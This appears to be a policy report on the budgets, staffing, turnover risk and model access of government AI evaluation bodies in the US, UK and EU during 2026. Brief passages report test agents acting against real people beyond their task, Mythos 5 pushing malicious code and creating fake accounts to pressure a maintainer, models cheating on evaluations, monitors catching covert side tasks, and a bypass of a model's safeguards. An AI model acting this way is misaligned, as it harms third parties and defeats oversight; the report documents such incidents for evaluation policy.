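How much security a body needs depends on whether it holds the model itself. Some tests require a copy of the model's parameters, which a hostile state might try to steal. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a facility for such tests that has no connection to outside networks and could withstand attacks by states. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced processors, far fewer than developers use for training. At an assumed $40,000 each, these would cost about $5 million to $20 million. The memo estimates that setting up the whole center, including this facility, would cost $155 million to $275 million. It also warns that secure computing takes a long time to build, so a government has to start before it needs the facility.

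A body that tests models on the developer's servers does not need all this, but it still has to contain the agents it tests. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents in a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given them internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several of its teams worked on this with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that it could resume most testing by October 1. A body with a single technical team would have had to stop other work to do the same.

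### Which costs are fixed, and which can bodies share?

| Input | Fixed or variable | Can several bodies share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task suites and simulated networks | Fixed, until models outgrow them | Yes, if they keep the contents secret |
| Human baselines | Fixed for each task | Yes |
| Elicitation | Mostly variable | Tools and methods, but less of the work on a new model |
| Computing for test runs | Variable | Only by sharing results |
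| Human defenders in a network test | Variable | Only by sharing results |
| Trials with human subjects | Fixed for the design, variable for each new trial | Design and results |
| Secure facilities | Mostly fixed | Yes, if governments and developers trust the host |

Sharing is easiest for software and data, which cost almost nothing to copy. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use the UK institute's free tools, including Inspect and a version for hacking tests. Test tasks are riskier to share, because every additional body with a copy makes a leak more likely. If a developer trains a model on the tasks, even by accident, a high score no longer measures ability. METR keeps some tasks private and runs open-weight models on them only through hosting companies that agree to retain no data.

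### Why the fixed costs recur

Task suites for frontier models become outdated much sooner than good measuring instruments in most public laboratories, which can be used for years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold in a year. The best public models now have time horizons of about 27 hours.

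The useful life of a suite follows from this. If *H* is the horizon of today's best model and *L* is the longest horizon that the suite can measure, the suite lasts

3.6 × log₂(*L*/*H*) months

A suite that reaches twice the current horizon lasts 3.6 months, and each further doubling adds another 3.6. To last a year, it has to reach ten times the current horizon, or about 270 hours, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. At $150 an hour, one human attempt at a task of that length costs about $40,000, and three attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost $2.4 million. Each doubling of task length also doubles the cost of these baselines, so at some point a body has to replace measured human times with expert estimates, as METR already does for some tasks, and accept a less reliable measure.

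METR has already had this problem with the larger suite it released in January 2026. In its report on the three months to February, METR described the suite as nearly saturated, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Tests in other fields might last longer, but the experience with hacking gives little reason to expect that. The UK institute had moved from "The Last Ones", which a model first completed in April, to a series of harder networks. Two models solved the hardest, Zero Energy, in every completed run (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)), although the institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

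An outgrown test still has some uses. Zero Energy still separates the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. It could also show when open-weight models catch up, since they have recently trailed the best closed models by several months. A small body could do this testing with a larger body's older networks, but someone has to build a harder test for the newest closed models.

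Testing models on real software may be one way to reduce how often evaluators must build harder tests. In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, models attack real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category. Testers don't have to make the targets difficult, because the products' developers have spent years securing them. But the model also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and a government that runs such tests needs people who can confirm the flaws, keep them secret and get them fixed.

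### Can AI agents do the testing?

Agents already do part of the work. METR uses language models to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and people then check the flagged runs. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is a small example of what one person can do with AI, which wrote practically all the code for a useful check on a leading evaluator's central result. METR's pilot also suggests that the same staff can get more done with a newer model, at least on a well-defined programming task, and building a simulated network includes plenty of programming.

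Agents are much weaker at deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which have no simple answer key. Designing a test for a new danger takes the same kind of judgement, so an evaluation body's senior staff look harder to replace than those who write and repair its software.

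A testing body is also limited by how well it can monitor the model it tests. METR tested how well one model could notice that another was secretly pursuing a second task, and found that accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two. When a body tests the strongest model in the world, any model it uses as a monitor is at best equally strong. If the monitor comes from the same developer, the body also loses some independence.

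Automation therefore seems likely to reduce the staff needed for each test and raise spending on computing, without removing the need for a core of experts. It may not lower the total cost, because cheaper runs make it reasonable to do more of them, and more runs produce more suspicious cases for people to review.

### A yearly cost for hacking tests

Suppose a government wants to test 12 frontier models a year for hacking ability, about as many as the UK institute tests across all fields. The estimate below combines the published prices with assumptions about staffing, including that each employee costs $250,000 a year, or $5,000 a week. This is roughly $150 an hour over a working year, though public pay scales may be lower.

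| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two new simulated networks | 5 engineers all year; $250,000 per network for an outside security firm | $1.75m |
| 30 new tasks with human baselines | 2 staff; 4 attempts per task, 30 hours each, at $150 an hour | $1.04m |
| Secure test environment | 3 engineers; $250,000 for equipment and hosting | $1.00m |
| Leadership, reports and contact with developers | 2 staff | $0.50m |
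| **Fixed cost** | 12 staff | **$4.29m** |
| Testers | 4 people for 2 weeks per model | $0.48m |
| Computing | $91,000 per model | $1.09m |
| **Variable cost** | about 2 full-time staff | **$1.57m** |
| **Total** | about 14 staff | **$5.86m** |

The computing figure assumes 12 runs on each of three networks at $430 a run, and six runs of each of 100 tasks at $50 a run. That comes to about $45,500, which the estimate doubles to cover elicitation and restarts. The total excludes offices, human defenders, trials with human subjects and any facility for holding a model's parameters.

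On these assumptions, each model costs about $490,000 to test, and nearly three quarters of the total is fixed. A body that tested only three models a year would pay almost $1.6 million for each. To bring the average cost within 50 percent of the variable cost, a body would have to test about 65 models a year, so one that stays near 12 never reaches minimum efficient scale. Several bodies could share the networks, tasks and baselines, which make up almost half of the total cost.

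Three assumptions could change the cost estimate. If the new tasks had to be ten times as long to keep up with a year of progress, baselines would cost $5.4 million instead of $0.54 million, and the total would rise to $10.7 million. If each network run cost $10,000, as METR allowed in its training study, the total would be about $14 million. Most of that would be variable cost, which would greatly reduce the advantage of a large body. If agents replaced half of the seven people who build networks and tasks but doubled the spending on computing, the body would save $0.9 million on staff and spend $1.1 million more on computing.

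## What staff and budget are enough?

The US center had about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Two published estimates of what it needs are far higher, at $84 million a year and $67 million to $155 million a year. Both cover a lot of work besides testing and come from people who wanted a larger center, so they don't show how small a body can be and still produce reliable findings. Other evidence is patchy, but it suggests that roughly $10 million a year can pay for credible tests in one field, and that covering all the major risks takes at least five times as much.

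### The Institute for Progress estimate

The $84 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which published it in 2026 after Anthropic released Claude Mythos. IFP listed the tasks the Trump administration had given the center, most of them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and estimated the staff needed for each. It spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies, such as the UK institute.

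In this model, each employee costs about $351,000 a year. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest regular grade on the federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplies that by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's budget, to cover benefits and other running costs. Dividing IFP's dollar amounts by the cost per employee gives almost exactly whole numbers, which are presumably the headcounts IFP used to calculate them.

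| Group of tasks | Yearly cost | Implied staff | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m | 10 | Joint research, hackathons |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 | Task suites, tests for backdoors, standards for secure data centres |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7m | 39 | Testing new models, analysing AI use abroad |
| Sharing findings and working with industry | $10.2m | 29 | International standards, joint projects with companies |
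| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about $32m | – | – |
| **Total** | **$84m** | **148, plus support staff** | |

IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. It adds 10 percent for other overheads, then 10 percent of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. With one support employee for every six technical ones, these rates give about $79 million. IFP's total is $84 million, so its estimate presumably includes a few more items. IFP calls this total "at least" $84 million in one place and "up to" $84 million in another.

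At 8 percent, computing would cost nearly $6 million a year. That would pay for tests in about five fields if each field cost as much as the hacking tests discussed earlier, which came to $1.1 million for 12 models. It would not be enough if models had to train other models during the tests. If each run on a simulated network cost $10,000, the hacking tests alone would cost more than $9 million.

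A more doubtful assumption is that the center's tests can run for many years before they need major updates. IFP therefore expects to move many of the 70 people in the second group to other work after the first wave. But some hacking tests became too easy for models within months. If the center has to keep rebuilding its tests, it can't move those people, and $84 million may be too low for the tasks on the list.

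But many of those tasks aren't testing. The center would represent American interests in standards bodies, help intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI projects, and help set up a system for banks and utilities to report AI-enabled attacks. The two groups that include testing account for $38.3 million of the $52 million in direct staff costs, and part of that is for standards and analysis. However, IFP leaves out some testing costs because it expects other departments to help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A country without such departments would have to pay for that expertise itself.

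IFP also priced a "limited" center at $26 million a year, which at the same rates would pay for about 50 to 60 people. They would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write basic standards and hold meetings twice a year. IFP describes this as the smallest version that would still contribute meaningfully to the Action Plan. It is the closest thing to a threshold in either document, though it covers a long list of government tasks, not just credible testing.

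IFP openly wants the larger version. It suggests that the administration request about $84 million for fiscal 2028, partly because the figure would anchor negotiations with Congress. It also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if its center received the same share of government spending as the UK's. That comparison may be politically useful, but it is weak evidence of how much testing costs.

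### The Federation of American Scientists memo

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo proposes an enlarged center with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The annual running cost is roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, compared with about $570,000 for each of the 148 people in IFP's model. Much of the difference probably comes from the secure computing facility in the memo's plan.

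The proposed center's three main jobs would be testing models, responding to emergencies, and doing research on alignment, control and security. As part of the emergency role, its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call urgent meetings of senior national security officials.

The staffing plan doesn't separate these jobs, so readers can't work out from the memo what testing alone would cost. Technical research, which combines evaluations with alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work inside), would have 40 to 60 percent of staff. Security operations, which covers attempts to misuse models and the protection of the center, would have another 25 to 35 percent. The rest would work on policy and support.

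The setup cost makes the proposal considerably more expensive than its yearly budget suggests. Spread over the five years of the center's proposed initial authorisation by Congress, it adds $31 million to $55 million a year, bringing the yearly total to between $98 million and $210 million. The processors would account for only a small part of the setup cost, as the cluster is modest. Most of the money would presumably go on defending the facility against foreign states, which existing data centres cannot do, according to the memo.

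Some evaluation bodies can start without this facility. The memo suggests starting with core evaluations and borrowing secure computers from the Department of Energy.

The memo came out of a six-month, part-time fellowship for people advancing policy ideas, so it is advocacy too. But it credits the existing center, then on $10 million a year, with consistently rigorous evaluations that had earned the trust of industry and government, which counts against a high threshold. If that is right, the case for $67 million or more rests mainly on the extra jobs, the number of models and fields, and the secure facility. It doesn't show that a $10 million body can't produce a sound report.

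### The sums before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to give the US center a basis in law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The text would close the center five years after the bill became law, although it authorises funding for six.

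For this money, the center would test American and foreign models, arrange voluntary evaluations with developers, help write standards, check whether companies adopt them, and compare American progress with that of rival countries. It would have no power to regulate.

Transformer reports that a procedural rule limits how much a bill can allocate to an agency and that the ceiling for the center was $20 million, so the figure isn't an estimate of what these duties cost. Its sources said the rule stopped amendments for more money before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports instead that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million a year at the committee's June meeting and then withdrew it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also reports the withdrawal. The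 accounts are easier to reconcile if he withdrew it because of the rule.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but admitted that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for a full House vote. At a hearing in July he said the right amount would probably be closer to $100 million a year. The draft Great American AI Act, which he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, includes $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

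None of these reports breaks down the $100 million. It is a round number similar to IFP's estimate and the UK institute's budget, and Obernolte may have had either in mind. It shows what he, as the bill's sponsor, thinks is reasonable, but it isn't a third independent estimate. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat both favoured more money, as did OpenAI, according to ABC News. OpenAI is one of the companies whose models the center tests.

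The administration's request is smaller and much more detailed. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for the center, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million increase. The increase would provide $11 million for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, apparently because it counts an inflation adjustment as part of the increase.

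Staff account for less than a third of the $16 million request, so an estimate that multiplies headcount by salary would miss most of the budget. The request includes 34 new posts, but NIST expects them to be vacant for a quarter of the first year on average, so pay and benefits come to only about $5.1 million. Research contracts account for $3 million, other outside services for $2.1 million and equipment for $1.8 million.

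The same document proposes cutting NIST's biotechnology programme by 35 percent, to $38 million. A small center can borrow expertise from its host, so the cut could leave the center with fewer biologists to call on even if its own budget more than doubles. However, NIST plans no cut in permanent biotechnology posts.

In April, House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work. Their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) notes that the center received only $10 million of the $55 million Congress gave NIST for AI in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills for fiscal 2027 on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, so the center's budget remained unsettled.

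### What small evaluators can do

METR and Apollo Research show that an organization can do useful evaluations without being very large. Each concentrates on a few questions instead of trying to cover every risk. METR studies how well models work on their own and how much they speed up AI research. Apollo, based in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who train and use them. METR meets most of the conditions for credible work in its area without a government's legal powers or the backing of a national laboratory.

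IFP looked at METR's staffing when it set its ratio of technical to support staff, but its report doesn't compare METR's total headcount or spending with either version of the US center. That comparison would have been a useful check on the $26 million figure. If a few dozen people can run a respected programme in one field, only the number of fields a basic center covers and its other duties could justify a staff of 50 or 60.

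A government body would still cost more than a small evaluator of the same quality. METR can choose its questions and stop work on one that it can no longer measure well, but a minister may ask a government body about chemical weapons one week and hacking the next. METR can also set its own salaries, while a government body usually has to follow public pay rules. Some tests also require secret information. The Federation of American Scientists memo gives the example of testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons design, which involves data that a government would be unlikely to give to an ordinary private group.

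The US center is a closer comparison. FedScoop reports that the center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. Its published tests suggest that a body of this size can do credible work on hacking, at least with NIST's help, but they don't show that it can cover its whole mandate equally well.

NIST's targets give a rough idea of what a larger budget would buy. With the $16 million increase, the center would publish 8 reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with 4 and 5 without it.

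| Yearly budget | Reports in 2027 | Budget per report | Reports in 2029 | Budget per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11m | 4 | $2.8m | 5 | $2.2m |
| $27m | 8 | $3.4m | 12 | $2.3m |

The 2029 figures assume that the budgets stay the same. Under these targets, the larger center would spend no less per report, even after two years to adjust. That is surprising if most of the cost of testing is fixed. One explanation is that the extra money would pay for new kinds of tests as well as more reports, which would raise the fixed cost too. The budget also covers unpublished tests and work on standards. The targets are only plans, and the center has since stopped publishing.

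### Pay and hiring rules

A body can have a large enough budget and still fail to hire the staff it needs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that recruiting for government is hard, and that it is even harder to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more at a company.

Under NIST's request, its specialists would earn either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. IFP assumes $195,200 for a typical technical employee, which is 15 percent more than the higher salary and 36 percent more than the lower. It thinks the center must pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the normal federal ceiling, which NIST can do through special categories for scientists. If IFP is right about pay, NIST will struggle to fill its 34 posts with the people it wants, or will have to hire people with less experience.

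The House bill would ease the problem for a few of them. It would let the Commerce Secretary hire experts outside the usual rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, currently around $290,000, which is about 70 percent more than the highest salary in NIST's request. But the bill allows only 15 such appointments, or three in each of five fields if divided evenly.

The budget could support a higher cap. Basic pay for 15 people at the maximum rate would total about $4.4 million, just over a fifth of a $20 million budget. The cap is also loosely drafted, because it applies to everyone appointed under a subsection that covers ordinary employees too. Read literally, it would limit the whole center to 15 staff. Lawmakers evidently don't intend that, and Roll Call describes it as a cap on experts. Obernolte also offered an amendment to remove the cap, but withdrew the amendment,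 saying that the right number wasn't yet clear.

Kratsios's answer to the pay gap is to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". Someone may accept a lower salary for two years out of public spirit or curiosity, and will arrive with recent knowledge of how AI companies work. But half of a team on two-year tours leaves in an average year. If a newcomer needs six months to learn the body's tests, the body gets 18 months of full work from each person. Some will return to the companies whose models they tested, so the body also needs rules on conflicts of interest.

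Agencies can also lend staff to one another, and universities can lend researchers to the government, but IFP considers these methods too piecemeal to sustain even its limited center. IFP also supports a proposed NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could take private money for fellowships. An evaluation body should be careful about how much of this money comes from AI companies, since fellows paid by a developer might later test that developer's models.

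### When a field depends on one person

The US center has a strong technical reputation for its size. Transformer attributes part of this to a few well-known people, including Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, whom it identified as the center's head of AI safety in mid-2026. Such people help a small body because developers take them seriously, but they are hard to replace.

Turnover among the center's directors shows how quickly that can become a problem. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). Better pay would not have saved Burns's job, and his experience at a leading AI company, which such a body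 needs, seems to have counted against him.

Large bodies can have this weakness too. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. That gives the institute influence, but if she left, it could lose both a technical leader and direct access to the prime minister.

Teams below the leadership can be very small. Only two of the 34 new posts in NIST's request are for specialists in offensive hacking. None of the job titles mentions biology or chemistry, although the request covers chemical and biological threats. Some of the researchers may have that background, and the center can ask other agencies for help, but the plan doesn't guarantee that the center will have its own specialist.

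A second or fourth specialist reduces the risk that a field loses all its specialists within a year. If each has the same chance *p* of leaving in that year, independently of the others, and no replacements arrive before it ends, the risk for a field with *n* specialists is *pⁿ*.

| Chance that each person leaves | One specialist | Two specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 2.3% | 0.05% |
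| 25% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% (two-year tours) | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |

These turnover rates are assumptions, not measurements from any evaluation body. Adding a second specialist reduces the risk most. At 25 percent turnover, going from one specialist to two cuts the chance of having none left in the field by almost 19 percentage points, and going from two to four cuts it by about another 6.

The chance of losing all expertise in at least one field grows with the number of fields. Suppose a body has five fields and each person has a 25 percent chance of leaving during the year. The chance that at least one field will lose all its specialists is 76 percent with one specialist per field, 28 percent with two, and 2 percent with four. A body that assigns one person to each risk on its list will therefore have a gap somewhere in most years.

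If specialists stay for two years on average and replacing one takes six months, each post is empty a fifth of the time. A field with one specialist post then has nobody for about 73 days a year, compared with about 15 days for a field with two posts and less than a day for one with four. These figures don't include the time new hires need before they can run the tests alone. Even 15 days can matter, because testers may get only a week or two with a model before its release.

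Departures aren't always independent, though. A company may hire half a team, or several people may resign after a political decision they dislike. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of an event that removes everyone in a field. With 25 percent ordinary turnover, the chance of losing all four specialists rises from 0.4 to 5.4 percent, and more hiring cannot bring it below 5 percent. Written procedures and well-documented test software help more than extra hiring in this case, because a new team can use them.

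Losing everyone is also an extreme case. Tests like the ones for hacking need people to build the networks, run the models and review suspicious results, so four specialists may be the minimum. With 25 percent turnover, a team of four has a 26 percent chance of losing at least two people in a year. It might then have to skip a model or leave a result unchecked.

### Three sizes

The ranges in this table are inferences from the cost and staffing figures above. No government or think tank has published them as standards. They are based on IFP's cost of about $350,000 per employee, so a country with lower salaries could pay less.

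| Type of body | Staff | Yearly budget | Findings it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that interprets others' results | 5–10 | $2m–4m | What published tests mean for its own country, and how far to trust them |
| Specialist in one field | 15–25 | $8m–16m | What new frontier models can do in that field |
| Body covering all major risks | 100–200 | $50m–100m, plus any secure facility | Capabilities and safeguards across fields, with some research of its own |

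A unit that interprets results doesn't need its own task suites. Its staff read other bodies' reports and explain to ministers what follows from them. They might point out that ten failed attempts don't rule out a success rate of 20 percent, or that a simulated network had no human defenders. They can also use free software to run existing tests on open-weight models, and check how models behave in the national language. At least two of them should have run evaluations themselves, since people who haven't will miss many of the ways a test can go wrong. The unit can't offer an independent finding about a new closed model.

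The range for a specialist body is based on the earlier estimate for hacking, which was $5.9 million for about 14 staff and 12 models. That estimate assumed each employee costs $250,000. Using IFP's higher figure raises it to about $7.3 million, and adding two support staff brings it to $8 million. Much longer tasks or much more expensive runs would raise it to between $13 million and $16 million.

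A body specializing in biology would spend less on computing for simulated networks and more on laboratory work. Participants' pay alone could cost $2 million in a large trial with human subjects, so a body of this size could afford one only occasionally. In either field, a specialist body could give a government first-hand findings about a new model, but would have to rely on others for everything outside its field.

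Five such fields would cost $40 million to $80 million if they shared nothing. Sharing a test environment and management would save some of that, but a body covering every major risk would also spend money on advising ministers and researching better methods. The range of $50 million to $100 million includes the UK institute's budget of about $80 million and IFP's $84 million, and overlaps with the lower part of the Federation of American Scientists' range. IFP used the UK institute as one of its benchmarks, so the agreement between those two figures is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

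The US center has been expected to do the work of a full-sized body on a budget suited to specializing in one field. The $20 million in the House bill would reduce this mismatch but not eliminate it. It could pay for two fields at about $8 million each, leaving $4 million for standards, foreign comparisons and the center's other duties. If the center split the money among five fields, each would get $4 million, half of what the hacking estimate requires, and the center might not be able to do credible work in any of them.

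## Do small bodies get worse access to models?

Small evaluation bodies probably get worse access to new models than large ones, but size did not decide the biggest access disputes of 2026. The UK institute, the largest of these bodies, lost early access to some new American models for several weeks in the autumn, when the White House wanted American testers to go first. The EU's cybersecurity agency, backed by a market of 27 countries, still needed about three months of talks before it could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.

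### Why a developer might turn a small body away

Pre-deployment access is mostly voluntary. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) points out that leading developers chose to let the UK institute test their models before release. A June 2026 executive order lets the US government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) notes that developers don't have to take part.

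To give an evaluation body access to a model, the developer's engineers have to set up the access, switch off safeguards and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A body that wants access therefore has to be worth that work to the developer.

Each extra tester also adds a security risk. During the UK institute's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic still paused some outside hacking tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If every tester had a 1 percent chance of a serious incident in a year, a developer with ten testers would face an almost 10 percent chance of at least one.

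Each additional tester benefits a developer less than the one before. Suppose, using invented figures, that finding every serious flaw before release is worth $4 million to a developer, that each competent tester finds half of the flaws the others missed, and that serving a tester costs $300,000. The first tester is worth $2 million, the second $1 million, the third $500,000 and the fourth $250,000, so the developer stops after three. At that point, a small body that would find only a tenth of the remaining flaws is worth $50,000, far less than the $300,000 needed to serve it.

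Access and expertise also reinforce each other. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective staff. A body without such access will find it harder to hire the experts who could persuade a developer to grant it.

The example is too pessimistic about some small bodies, though. A developer that has already prepared its model for three outside testers can serve a fourth more cheaply. A small body with an unusual skill, such as testing safeguards in a language the others don't speak, may find flaws they missed. An outside tester also isn't necessarily the weakest point in a developer's security. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK institute, has said AI companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

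### Five sources of bargaining power

A body's own quality is only one reason for a developer to cooperate with it.

| Source of power | Why a developer would care | Clearest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The body finds flaws that the company missed | UK institute |
| Market size | A refusal could cost the company sales or goodwill | EU, US |
| Legal powers | A refusal could lead to a fine or a ban | EU AI Office |
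| Being the home government | The government can restrict what the company exports | US |
| Acting jointly | One arrangement satisfies several governments | EU, for its 27 members |

Expertise is the only factor that depends mainly on the body's own staff and budget. The others depend on its government, so a tiny body in a powerful country may get better access than a large one elsewhere. The US center had access agreements with five leading developers by May 2026, although its budget was a fraction of the UK institute's.

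Small bodies in small countries have the least to offer developers in exchange for access to models. Their countries lack a large market and are rarely home to a frontier developer, so these bodies have to rely on expertise and cooperation with others.

### Who could test Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best test of the argument, because the company restricted them from the start and several governments wanted them.

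| Model | In the US | UK institute | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Government and selected companies | Tested it before the rollout | Had an offer, but no working access in early June |
| Mythos 5 (June) | More than 100 approved organisations | Tested it | Gained access by September 10 |
| Mythos 5.1 (early September) | Selected organisations | Did not test it before release | Had no access in September |

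Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. The UK institute found that the model could solve 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks. No model had solved any such task before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first to finish the simulated company network "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

*Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reports that at the start of June the UK institute was still the only government body outside the US known to have had access to Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in April that the company was keen to share the model with allied governments. Canada's finance minister thought Mythos was serious enough to concern every finance minister, but there was no public sign that Canada's institute had been able to test it.

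Over the spring, the EU's AI Office sought model access in talks with Anthropic but did not get it. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI took advantage of this by offering the European Commission access to its own new model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Competition between developers can therefore help a body that has little power over any one of them.

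Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on May 28, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for early users (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, but the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also had to agree on how much Anthropic would see of the EU's own systems while ENISA used Mythos on them. A small body with no secure computers and few lawyers would struggle with such terms even if a developer wanted to help it.

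On June 12, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic took both models down for everyone. Some early users of Mythos Preview, including the security company Dragos, kept their access, but ENISA was among those cut off (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*).

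The US government then cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and institutions (The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026)). It lifted the wider restrictions on June 30. Fable 5 became available to the public again, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The UK institute was still allowed to test Mythos 5.

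In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute tested OpenAI's Astra model around the same time, so it still had access to at least one American developer's models.

On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Its access to Mythos was for defensive use only and did not include version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA could look for weaknesses in European systems, a narrower task than measuring everything the model could do for an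 attacker.

Two weeks later, on September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models (Reuters, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*). An unnamed official said, "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

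On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher, summarizing that report, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times reported that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

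The UK institute's later work fits the report. On December 1 it published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards disabled (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)), and it almost certainly needed OpenAI's help to run them. The tests don't show whether Anthropic has restored the same access to its most restricted models. On November 30 Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams in the American public sector (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)).

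### What decided access

Expertise helps explain why the UK institute saw Mythos Preview before any other known foreign government body, but it did not protect the institute's access in September. Although the US center has far less money, its government could decide who got access first.

The center's advantage comes from the country it belongs to, and a change of policy at home could take it away. The request came from another office, and the White House could presumably have given the testing to a different agency, so this isn't evidence that the center bargains well.

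The companies were formally free to refuse the request, but they probably felt strong pressure to comply. In June the same government's Commerce Department had shown that it could force Anthropic to withdraw a product within days of its launch.

The reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less clear than the later request suggests. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could have the model, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which the UK institute tested. The July incident happened in between, and Anthropic may have withheld the new version partly because it no longer trusted the institute's test environment. The official's description of a policy covering every new model suggests instead that the White House was behind the decision, but such a policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra in the same week. Both causes may have contributed.

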